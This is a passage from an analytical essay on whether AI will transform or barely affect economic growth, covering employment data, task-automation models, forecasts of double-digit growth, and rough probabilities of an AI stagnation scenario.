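If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the effect might show up in employment before productivity. The best-known evidence concerns early-career workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to find a 13 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline. Soto and colleagues cite later research suggesting that firms are hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employ.

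One would expect this decline if AI did the simple tasks that firms used to give beginners. But technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before the decline began. When firms stop hiring for any reason, young workers tend to suffer first. Highfill and Samuels find the opposite across industries, with AI use linked to a shift towards younger and less educated workers. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* calls the evidence inconclusive and says claims of harm to particular groups are premature. Carollo and colleagues are a little less cautious and accept that AI is having some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations.

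American companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. Employers normally lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people a month, so these cuts were about 1 percent of the total for those six months. The true number could be higher or lower, because a company may blame AI when the real cause is falling sales, or keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity.

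Workers' share of national income has fallen, as it would under automation. Pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, the International Business Times reported, and 2026 may become the first year below half since records began in 1929. This measure is lower than the conventional 60 percent because it leaves out the earnings of the self-employed and divides by a total that includes the wear and tear on machines. The share was already falling long before generative AI. High profits at the companies that sell chips and computing would also reduce the share, even if their customers had not replaced any workers.

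### Does AI matter little, or is it early?

AI's small effects on productivity so far could mean that firms have already found most of its good uses, or that they have barely begun to reorganise around it, as happened at first with electricity and computers. Carollo and colleagues think it is still early and expect large, lasting effects on productivity. They base this on how fast AI is improving and spreading, because the productivity data cannot yet support it.

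It will be hard to tell the two apart from national productivity alone, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the share of working hours in which people use AI doubles from 6 to 12 percent by the end of 2028, and AI makes those hours a quarter more productive. Productivity would rise by a further 1.5 percent, or about 0.75 points a year for two years. But in Demirer and colleagues' study, the gain in releases was only a sixth of the gain in commits. If gains in other work shrank by as much, AI would contribute about 0.12 points a year, which is below the stagnation line and far too small to detect in the statistics.

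Other indicators should diverge sooner. The thresholds in this table are rough, but someone who holds either view should be able to say in advance what would count against it.

| Indicator | Latest figure | By end of 2028 if AI matters little | By end of 2028 if it is early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | just over 21% | levels off near 25% | passes 30% |
| Working hours with AI | just under 6% | stays below 8% | reaches 12% or more |
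| Software releases | up 30% | little further gain | start to catch up with code |
| Productivity in exposed industries | usual lead over others | the same lead | a clearly wider lead |
| GDP if data-centre building slows | not yet known | growth falls back | gains from use replace part of the loss |

The software company's experience somewhat supports the view that it is early. Its developers gained more the longer they used AI, and in a simpler comparison their output was 1.5 times its old level after three months and almost double after nine. A firm that judged AI after three months would have missed much of the benefit. But AI models also improved over those months, so experience may explain only part of the gain.

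If output per hour grew by 3 percent or more a year for two years, with the fastest gains in the industries that use AI most, it would be very hard to argue that AI matters little. Two more years of ordinary growth would be weaker evidence. It would rule out only the fastest forecasts, because people who expect AI to take decades to spread also predict it. Even the faster growth might be a one-time gain. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes gains of this kind, which fade once everyone has adopted a technology.

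The strongest evidence against the view that it is still early for AI would be continued low use despite better and cheaper models. If people still used AI in only 6 or 7 percent of their working hours at the end of 2028, lack of time would be an unconvincing explanation, because workers can already open a chatbot whenever they like. It would be more likely that AI did not help them with the rest of their work.

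## Whether automating many tasks would speed up growth

If AI spreads through firms and takes over half of the work that people do today, the economy could grow faster than it ever has, or only slightly faster than it does now. Much depends on how quickly this happens and how much the remaining tasks hold back everything else.

### When half of all tasks become free

How far scarce tasks hold back output depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution. At a σ of 0.5, the usual formula for combining tasks becomes very simple. Suppose AI can do half of all tasks and only people can do the other half. If a is the output of the AI tasks and b is the output of the human ones, total output is

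Y = 1 / (0.5/a + 0.5/b)

Initially, a and b are both 1, so Y is 1. If AI makes its tasks ten times as productive, Y rises to 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or 1.82. If AI does them for free in unlimited amounts, 0.5/a falls to zero and Y reaches 2. Better AI could not raise Y further, because b is still 1.

In that calculation, the workers whom AI replaced don't move to other tasks, so they add nothing to output. If they all move to the human tasks, twice as many people do those tasks, b rises to 2 and Y reaches 4. Output then stops rising unless AI becomes able to do more tasks or people get better at the tasks they still do.

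If AI can do 90 percent of tasks, human tasks make up the other tenth and the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.1/b). Output rises tenfold if no workers change tasks. If everyone whose task is automated moves to a human task, each human task has ten times as many people and output rises a hundredfold. An accountant can't quickly become an electrician, and ten times as many electricians would need more vans and tools, so the real gain would start near tenfold and take years to approach a hundredfold.

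As with Erdil and Besiroglu's one-time gains, the pace of automation matters as much as its extent. An economy that got a fourfold gain from automating half its tasks over 20 years would grow by about 7 percent a year during that time, and so would one that got a hundredfold gain from automating nearly all of them over 66 years.

The gains are also very sensitive to σ, as the table shows.

| σ | Half of tasks free, workers stay | Half free, workers move | 90% free, workers stay | 90% free, workers move |
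|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 10 times | 215 times | about 2,200 times |

Nobody has directly measured σ for the tasks AI might take over. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.3. They start from estimates of how easily firms replace workers with machines, most of which fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and argue that the elasticity for tasks must be lower. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 but note that published estimates range from below one to above one.

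Spending on computers is some evidence that σ is below one. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their income on it as it became cheaper. But Jones and Tonetti find that computers' share of business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3 percent. Their data end before most of the data-centre boom, however, and older computers could not take on new kinds of work by themselves as AI can.

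With σ at 0.3, the gains from even very large advances look small. Jones and Tonetti take cognitive work to be a third of GDP and calculate that output would rise by only 18 percent if machines did all of it for free. This is again the gain if the people who had done that work don't find something else to do, and it would be larger if they did.

### Seventy years of automation

No statistical office records when machines took over each task, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate it. For each industry, the tool listed 100 or more tasks that were needed in 1950 and still are, such as painting the outside of a car, and estimated how much of each task machines did in each decade. By these estimates, the share of tasks done by machines in American private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. In an average year, machines took over about 1.7 percent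 of the tasks that people were still doing.

Jones and Tonetti combined these estimates with official productivity statistics to split TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + machines' share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else unrelated to machines. For private business since 1950, the figures are roughly 1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs, and the gap was at least 3 points in every industry in the study. The slow human progress is less surprising given that the statistics already account for better education. A graduate today is probably not much quicker at solving equations by hand than a graduate was in 1950.

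On this account, switching a task to a machine adds nothing to growth at first. A supermarket installs self-service tills once they cost no more than cashiers, so the switch initially saves nothing. The savings come later, as the tills get cheaper while cashiers do not. If firms had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, 87 percent of later TFP growth would have been lost, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did.

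AI may not follow this pattern. On one set of software tasks, AI costs about 3 percent as much as a person, so a firm can save a lot as soon as a model is good enough. Jones and Tonetti get their result by assuming that machines become competitive gradually, and they accept that a sudden change would bring an immediate gain.

Jones and Tonetti's estimates also depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If machines had taken over tasks half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the gap of 3.6 points in private business would shrink to 0.1. In their January draft, they put the gap at 5 points or more in every industry and called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in the results. By March they had lowered the 5 to 3. We can be reasonably confident that machines have improved faster than people, but not about how much faster.

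### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then project future growth using a model in which machines help produce ideas as well as goods, new ideas improve the machines, and better machines take over more tasks. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth rises from about 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate.

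In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. An infinite income means only that the model breaks down. The simulation also starts from growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate, so the economy would have to change a great deal before it could follow this path.

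If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. But in the slower simulation, growth looks the same for 75 years whether or not machines ever learn those tasks. Forecasting growth in the 2030s therefore doesn't require knowing whether AI will ever be able to do a job like running a kindergarten.

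The gap between the two futures comes mostly from how fast machines take over tasks. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for the strength of the feedback from growth to ideas and back to growth:

Φ ≈ (0.5 + 1.43 × x) / 3

Here x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If Φ is above 1, growth keeps accelerating until it explodes, and if Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles. The dividing line is an x of about 1.75. At the historical x of 1.7, Φ is about 1, and at the computer industry's x of 4, it is about 2. ChatGPT's estimates could easily be wrong by more than the difference between 1.7 and 1.75, so the model can't show whether growth would eventually explode. The result that any explosion would take decades to build up is more robust.

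Critics mostly dispute the speed of automation rather than the economics. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that by July the fastest scenario had growth of 13 percent in 2040, and argues that it should be at least 30 percent because automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti's model also assumes that either a machine or a person does each task, so it leaves out the possibility that AI makes people better at their own tasks, for example by helping a nurse make a diagnosis. If AI can make people much more productive at the tasks they keep, weak links will hold back growth less than the model suggests.

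Chad Jones, the Stanford economist who wrote the paper with Christopher Tonetti, has a simpler reason for caution. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1880. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time without a lasting change in the rate. Growth might have slowed without them, and AI might likewise only keep it at 2 percent for a while longer.

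Steady 2 percent growth is good evidence that a technology can transform daily life without speeding up growth. It is weaker evidence about machines that could do nearly everything, because every earlier technology left people a large share of the work, including almost all the research. Jones calls the "business as usual" outcome possible but pessimistic. He expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

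### Scenarios for 2030

The model by Korinek and colleagues at Anthropic's institute covers a much shorter period. Jones is a co-author, so its agreement with his other work on weak links is not independent confirmation. The user sets the share of tasks affected, how often AI is used, the saving per use, how often AI replaces a worker instead of helping one, and how many new tasks for people appear. The user also sets how hard it is for displaced workers to change occupation and how slowly wages adjust. The model then calculates growth, wages and unemployment.

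| Scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | Similar published forecasts | Effect on work by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Acemoglu, OECD | Unemployment up by a tenth of a point |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Goldman Sachs, Aghion and Bunel | About 4% fewer cognitive jobs |
| Extreme | 32% higher | Korinek and Suh, GATE | Nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say they are not predictions. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do and how firms will use it. When they put the median answers into the model, the result was close to the substantial scenario. This is useful evidence of what the public expects, but most respondents know little about AI research or economics.

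Data from 2026 can't rule out the extreme scenario, because almost all of the difference between the scenarios comes after 2027. If the whole 32 percent arrived in the three years to 2030, AI would be adding nearly 10 percent a year to output. The extreme scenario's gain is still far below what weak links would allow. AI does tasks that make up 30 percent of the wage bill, and with σ at 0.5, unlimited free labour on those tasks would roughly double output. The model's gain is smaller because AI is not free and firms need time to build the extra machines.

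In the extreme scenario, workers such as electricians also earn more because their tasks become the scarce weak links. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in all other occupations are 34 percent higher.

The model leaves out robots almost entirely, which is largely why Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. It also leaves out financial crashes, political reactions, and the possibility that people who lose their jobs spend less, causing others to lose theirs. Those omissions could make the growth estimate in the extreme scenario too high. Other omissions lower the estimate, including that of further improvement in machines that were already doing tasks before 2024.

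### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Some people in AI companies expect far more than 2 percent. Dario Amodei has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent a year, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has advised people to expect the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas argue that such rates are extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, though they call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities is already happening. Imas works for Google DeepMind, whose commercial interest would favour a higher forecast.

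Moll and Imas consider 4 to 5 percent a year a much more reasonable baseline, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous. At 4.5 percent, the economy would be about 94 percent larger after 15 years, compared with 35 percent at 2 percent. AI would have made it more than 40 percent larger than it would be without AI. Their argument is against explosive growth, but it is even less consistent with stagnation.

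They accept that growth theory doesn't rule out double-digit rates, and that an ordinary textbook model can produce them. But they argue that such models rely on five conditions that would all have to hold in the real world.

Automation would have to be fast and cover the whole economy. Suppose growth averages 10 percent for 15 years, and 2 points of that would have happened without AI. AI must then multiply output by about 3.1. If workers are free to move, about 43 percent of all tasks would have to become practically free by 2041 with σ at 0.5, and about 55 percent with σ at 0.3. Without robots, AI would have to take over roughly 70 percent of all cognitive work even with σ at 0.5. An optimist can reply that AI took over much of the work of writing code within four years, and that office work needs no new factories. Automating this much so quickly still seems to me the hardest condition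 to meet, but my doubt is about how soon AI will do the work, not about what would happen to growth if it did.

For growth to speed up, people would also have to keep spending heavily on the things AI makes. Statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending. If AI-made goods are 30 percent of spending and their output grows by 30 percent a year, they add 9 percentage points to growth. If they become so cheap that their share falls to 10 percent, the same increase in output adds only 3 points. The rest of spending goes to whatever is still scarce, including jobs too messy to automate, land, and services that people value because a person provides them. Imas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* that such services would remain scarce because people are scarce.

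The economist Phil Trammell offers an optimist's answer in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, arguing that goods which only people can provide will probably not keep labour's share of income high. Machines will make some things that stay valuable even when they are plentiful, and people who spend time at a concert will give up other pleasures that may by then be much better. But Trammell is writing about the long run, while Moll and Imas are writing about the next 15 years, when far more of what people buy will still need human work.

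Natural resources look like a weaker obstacle. Trammell and Korinek (2023) report in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that resources receive less than 5 percent of income, and that this share is not clearly rising. In one of the models they review, the long-run growth rate is the rate of technical progress divided by the share of income that goes to things nobody can build more of. Today those are mostly workers, who receive about 67 percent of income. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, growth is 1/0.67, or about 1.5 percent. If machines could replace workers, so that only land and resources were fixed, and these received 5 percent of income, growth would be 1/0.05, or 20 percent. Resources would still slow growth, but it would be more than ten times as fast as before.

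Faster growth would also require people to buy the output and firms to invest enough to produce it. If AI puts millions of people out of work, they will buy less, and firms may see no reason to build more machines. An optimist would answer that the income goes to the owners of the machines, who can spend it or invest it. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live mainly on income from capital tend to save more than wage earners, so the shift could raise investment. This is a good argument about the long run but a less convincing one about a sudden change, because a recession can last for years before investment recovers. Governments would also have to decide how to support people who had lost their wages.

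Moll and Imas's fourth condition is that AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of what the economy produces. Jones makes the related point that weak links may slow AI's benefits while speeding up its risks, because damage to one link can stop the whole chain. An attack that shut down the payment system would stop sales at shops that had nothing to do with AI. An optimist would say that AI can also find and repair security holes, and that a single attack lowers output without lowering the growth rate for long. At 10 percent growth, the economy would make up a 5 percent loss in about six months. Only frequent or very destructive attacks would keep growth low for a decade.

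The last condition is that AI automates research, making technology improve explosively. Double-digit growth may not require this. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent in 2030 even though AI-driven research adds very little and robots do not advance. Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines, growth would rise dramatically even if people still did all the research.

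If all five conditions were necessary and independent, and each had a 70 percent chance, the chance that all five hold would be only 17 percent. But they are probably linked, because AI that could do most jobs would also be better at research and at defending computer systems. That would make the combined chance higher. Moll and Imas are right that explosive growth needs several things to go well, but the number of conditions alone doesn't make such growth extremely unlikely.

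### A bet on 15 percent

Moll has bet on this view. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll stakes $40,000 and Andrew Ho stakes $200,000 against a total of $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted American GDP per person grows by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. The agreement compares output with its previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not count.

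At those odds, the bet favours MacAskill's side if the true chance is above 20 percent and Moll's side if it is lower. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) notes that this implies a probability of 20 percent, though nobody involved has to believe that exact figure. The blog sides with Moll.

The bet is a poor test of anything except very fast growth. If the economy grew by 12 percent in 2032, Moll would win, but the essay's claim that such rates were extremely unlikely would look wrong. If growth stayed at 2 percent, the result would be the same whether AI had done half of the country's work or none.

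### When machines do the research

Ideas get harder to find as people use up the easier ones. Jones and Tonetti's simulations include this through a standard formula:

growth of technology ∝ research effort / technology³

The cube means that after technology has doubled, keeping it growing at the same rate takes eight times as much research. A one-time increase in research effort, however large, therefore raises growth only temporarily. Suppose technology is improving by 1 percent a year and AI suddenly multiplies research effort by ten. Growth jumps to 10 percent and then fades, averaging about 6 percent over the first five years, 3 percent over the next five and 2 percent over the ten after that.

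AI could avoid this slowdown if the number of AIs doing research kept growing. Better AI would design better AI and cheaper chips, and firms could then run more copies. Whether that is enough depends on how large an improvement each one makes possible. If a 10 percent improvement leads to another of 8 percent, then 6.4 percent and so on, the improvements die out after adding up to about 50 percent. If it leads to one of 12 percent, then 14.4 percent and so on, they keep getting larger.

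Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study two feedback loops. In the first, progress in one field helps research in others, as when better software helps engineers design chips. In the second, higher output pays for more research. Each loop may be too weak to sustain itself, but growth becomes explosive if the two together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, complete automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere led to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years.

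In Korinek and colleagues' model, by contrast, AI's help with research raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. Korinek is an author of both papers, so the difference does not come from rival schools of economists. The Anthropic Institute's model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up, and it assumes that physical tasks still hold research back. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate is probably a lower bound for this reason. The six-year simulation is closer to the other extreme because it starts with software research fully automated, although OpenAI's own agents were still failing at more than half of its two- to four-hour research tasks in October.

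Physical work is the most obvious limit. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however many AI systems are available to analyze the results. Weak links also limit research itself. If half of all research tasks became free and σ were 0.5, research effort would at most quadruple, and by the formula above technology would eventually be about 60 percent better. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if AI takes over tasks fast enough. But the speed of automation in laboratories and factories is uncertain, and evidence from software companies is little help in estimating it.

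Another limit is that researchers can duplicate each other's work. Two teams that try the same experiment at the same time learn little more than one would. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research alone might or might not speed up growth, partly because nobody knows how well research divides among many workers. If a hundred times as many researchers produced a hundred times as much useful research, technology would eventually be 4.6 times as good. If duplication meant they produced only ten times as much, it would be 2.2 times as good.

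AI might also change what researchers choose to study. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose between ambitious research and small improvements. In the model, AI makes ambitious projects easier at first. But it also helps competitors, so each new product earns money for a shorter time before a better one replaces it. Past a certain level of automation, firms may prefer small, safe improvements. Total progress can still speed up because these improvements come more often, but it can also slow down.

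Early evidence from science is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite research on scientific papers from 1980 to 2025, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by about 5 percent. AI may not explain the whole difference in output, because productive scientists may be more likely to adopt it. More encouragingly, AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, increased basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown, relative to those whose structures were already known.

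The loop is most likely to be strong in AI research, because much of the work is software and a computer can check many of the results. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is some evidence that the loop has begun. For growth to speed up across the whole economy, the faster progress would have to spread to energy, medicine, construction and robots, where experiments take longer. I therefore expect automated research to speed up AI's progress at desk work more than it speeds up economic growth in the same years.

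### Automation without fast growth

Jones and Tonetti's history shows that a country can automate most of its work without explosive growth. By 2023, machines had taken over about 70 percent of the tasks that Americans still did in 1950, while TFP grew by little more than 1 percent a year. Machines had already taken over more than half of those tasks by the early 1990s, by a measure similar to the threshold for substantial automation.

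The same estimates suggest roughly how long it might take to happen again. If machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, they will have taken over half of today's remaining tasks after about 41 years, in 2066. At the computer industry's rate of 4 percent, it would take about 17 years, until 2042. These dates are based on counting all tasks equally. Firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first, so the tasks that account for half of the wage bill might be automated somewhat sooner.

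The elasticity of substitution, changes in what people spend their money on, and a shortage of customers could all reduce the growth that comes from a given amount of automation. The elasticity does not affect how many tasks AI can do, and it affects how many AI takes over only indirectly, through wages and investment. Changes in spending and a shortage of customers do not imply that AI has failed to do the work. Evidence about robots, adoption and automated research matters both for whether AI will automate many tasks and for whether that would speed up growth, because all three affect how soon machines take over tasks.

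GDP may also miss much of what automation does for people. Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that GDP growth is only weakly related to prosperity across the different ways technology might develop. People might often prefer a future with slower GDP growth to one with faster growth. For example, if AI found a cheap cure for a common disease, spending on hospitals could fall while everyone was better off.

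Weak links make explosive growth less likely, but they do not make stagnation likely unless automation stays narrow. Barak's figure for automating the software industry alone was right on the stagnation line, and with σ at 0.3 the gain would be less than half as large. But the 18 percent gain from automating all cognitive work would still add about 0.55 points a year if it took 30 years to arrive, which is well above the line. The 18 percent figure assumes that no displaced worker finds other work.

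## How probable stagnation is

The closest published figure to a probability of stagnation is 39 percent, the average chance that economists gave to "slow" AI progress by 2030 in the survey by Karger and colleagues. That is much too high as an estimate of stagnation, because AI in the slow scenario is useful and still improving, and by late 2026 real systems had already surpassed parts of it.

### Three futures for 2030

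The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Its final sample had 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questions took about eight hours to answer. Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is "a capable assisting technology for humans"; in the moderate one, it is "an effective collaborator"; and in the rapid one, it can surpass "the best human minds and workers". The table summarizes the details.

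| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student, but rarely solves hard problems in new ways | Automated labs make rapid advances, though "improvements rather than revolutions" | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all that take up to five days | No human freelancer does better |
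| Customer service | Resolves most complaints | Could replace nearly all staff | No human agent does better |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels a publisher would accept with normal editing | Novels that could win a Pulitzer Prize |
| Organising | Books a family holiday | Runs business projects that last several days | Runs a publishing company like a very good chief executive |
| Cars | None can drive everywhere a person can | Robotaxis can | Robotaxis are 99.9 percent safer than human drivers |
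| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do it in any American home as well as most people | Do it in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

An ability counted only if AI was about as reliable as a professional and cost no more than a professional's pay. On average, the economists gave the moderate scenario a 47 percent chance, the slow one 39 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. The AI specialists' answers were almost the same, and the superforecasters gave the slow scenario 45 percent. Individual economists differed widely, with a quarter giving the slow scenario at least 60 percent and another quarter giving it less than 17 percent.

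Respondents predicted which scenario a panel of experts would most often choose in 2030 as the best match, rather than directly predicting how good AI would be. In an earlier survey, respondents had predicted what share of such a panel would choose each scenario, and the institute that ran it later corrected how it had reported the answers, according to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The two questions can have very different answers. Someone certain that progress will be moderate may still expect 30 percent of a panel to call it slow.

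Karger and colleagues' wording avoids that problem but may have influenced the answers. They showed the economists the results of the earlier survey, in which the average expert expected 47.9 percent of the panel to choose the moderate scenario. The economists then gave that scenario a probability of 47.4 percent. The similarity could be a coincidence, but people who are unsure of a number tend to stay close to one they have just seen.

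### "Slow" compared with late 2026

In software, AI is already near the slow scenario or beyond it. METR put the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours in early 2026, though OpenAI's agents still failed at most of its four- to eight-hour research tasks in October. In mathematics, AI is far beyond the slow scenario, since it has solved problems that people had been unable to solve for decades. It is less clear that AI has reached the slow scenario in organising things, as the café in Stockholm with 120 eggs and no stove suggests. No car can yet drive itself everywhere a person can drive.

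If AI stopped improving today, a panel in 2030 would therefore probably choose the slow scenario, with an exception for mathematics. But it would also choose that scenario if AI had improved steadily in offices and hospitals while robots had made modest progress. The survey had no option below "slow", so people who expected a plateau had to choose the same answer as people who expected gradual improvement. The chance of a plateau must be well below 39 percent, and the chance of stagnation lower still.

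The survey's finding that economists disagree more about economics than about AI is good evidence that they differ over what very powerful AI would do, but it shows little about how much a plateau would matter. In Karger and colleagues' analysis, about 84 percent of the variation in the economists' forecasts of GDP growth to 2030 came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16 percent from disagreement about how a given amount of AI progress would affect the economy, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about how much progress there would be. However, this calculation treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one, so an economist who is sure of slow progress and one who is sure of moderate progress count as agreeing about AI.

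### Timelines

Forecasts of when AI will reach a high level also limit how probable a plateau can be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, asked about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median superforecaster gave an 80 percent chance of this happening by 2100, and the median expert gave a similar figure. Assuming it happens, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

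The superforecasters' two answers imply only about a 40 percent chance that AI will outperform the best people in every office job by 2047. But most of the other 60 percent is not stagnation, because AI could do half of all paid tasks without reaching that level. The same panel expected progress to continue in the near term. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median superforecaster put that date at 2028, and the median member of the public put it at 2037.

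Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, separates capability from diffusion more clearly than most forecasts. Alexander gives a 25 percent chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50 percent chance by 2034 and a 75 percent chance by 2045. The "diffusion gap" is the time between AI reaching that capability and actually doing half of those jobs. He gives a 25 percent chance that the gap is less than three years and a 50 percent chance that it is less than ten.

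The ten-year figure is based on the personal computer, which Alexander says took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after it became invaluable for them. AI has so far spread faster, and it can do some of the work of installing itself. Regulation is the main reason the gap could be longer, though Alexander notes that rules have delayed even Waymo's robotaxis by only about five years. Adding the two medians gives a rough date of the mid-2040s for AI to be in half of knowledge-work jobs. That is later than the late 2030s, which Alexander considers the most likely time, because the possibility of a long delay in either step moves the median back.

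Alexander leaves a 25 percent chance that AI will not reach this level until after 2045. The reasons include an unexpected limit to present methods, a shortage of computing power around 2028, and the possibility of being "fundamentally wrong about everything". That 25 percent covers both a lasting plateau and steady but slow improvement, so Alexander's estimate implies that the chance of a lasting plateau alone is below 25 percent.

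The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is at the fast end of the range. Its April report, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group's timelines had shortened slightly further.

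### From a plateau to stagnation

None of these forecasts gives a probability for stagnation itself, but they help to build one. A date is necessary first. Suppose that stagnation means AI is still near its late-2026 level at the end of 2036, and that over those ten years it adds less than 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Then

P(stagnation) = P(plateau) × P(little effect, given a plateau)

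If the chance of a plateau is between 10 and 20 percent, and the chance that AI would then have little effect is between 10 and 30 percent, the chance of stagnation is between 1 and 6 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, 15 and 20 percent, it is 3 percent.

The economists' answers suggest that 10 to 30 percent may be too low for the chance that AI has little effect. In the slow scenario, the median economist expected GDP to grow 2.0 percent a year to 2030, which is what official forecasters typically expect anyway. The median forecast for labour productivity growth was also 2.0 percent, both for 2030 and for 2050, compared with 1.94 percent in 2025. Taken literally, these figures mean most of the economists thought slow AI progress would add almost nothing to growth.

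But the same economists expected that in the slow scenario people would use generative AI in 25 percent of working hours by 2050, up from about 3 percent in 2024. If AI makes those hours a quarter more productive, labour productivity rises by about 5 percent over 25 years, or 0.2 points a year, which is right at the threshold for stagnation. The AI in their slow scenario is also weaker than what firms can already buy, at least for software. A range of 10 to 30 percent is therefore reasonable. Someone who finds Acemoglu's low forecast convincing could defend 50 percent, which would make stagnation 5 to 10 percent likely.

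### Why the cause of the plateau matters

A plateau in AI progress and a small economic effect tend to occur together, because customers who stop paying for AI also stop paying for its development. Suppose the chance of a plateau is 15 percent, and the chance of little economic effect is 20 percent with a plateau and 5 percent without one. The chance of both a plateau and little effect is then 0.15 × 0.20, or 3 percent. The overall chance of little effect is 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.05, or about 7 percent. If the two outcomes were independent, the chance of both would be 0.15 × 0.07, or about 1 percent.

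If AI stops improving, the chance that its economic effect will be small depends on the cause. A small effect is fairly likely if investors give up because customers see no benefit, but much less likely if governments halt development because AI has become dangerously capable. The table gives a rough judgement for each cause.

| Why AI stops improving | Chance by 2036 | Chance that AI then adds little | Chance of both |
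|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods reach a limit | 5% | 20% | 1.0% |
| Customers or investors give up | 5% | 35% | 1.75% |
| A war or blockade cuts off chips | 2% | 15% | 0.3% |
| Governments or companies call a halt | 3% | 10% | 0.3% |
| Any of these | 15% | 22% | about 3% |

These numbers are guesses, but some affect the total chance of stagnation much more than others. Doubling the chance of a war over chips would hardly change the total, while doubling the chance that customers give up on AI would raise it to about 5 percent. Evidence about whether firms get value from AI therefore deserves more attention than evidence about chip factories.

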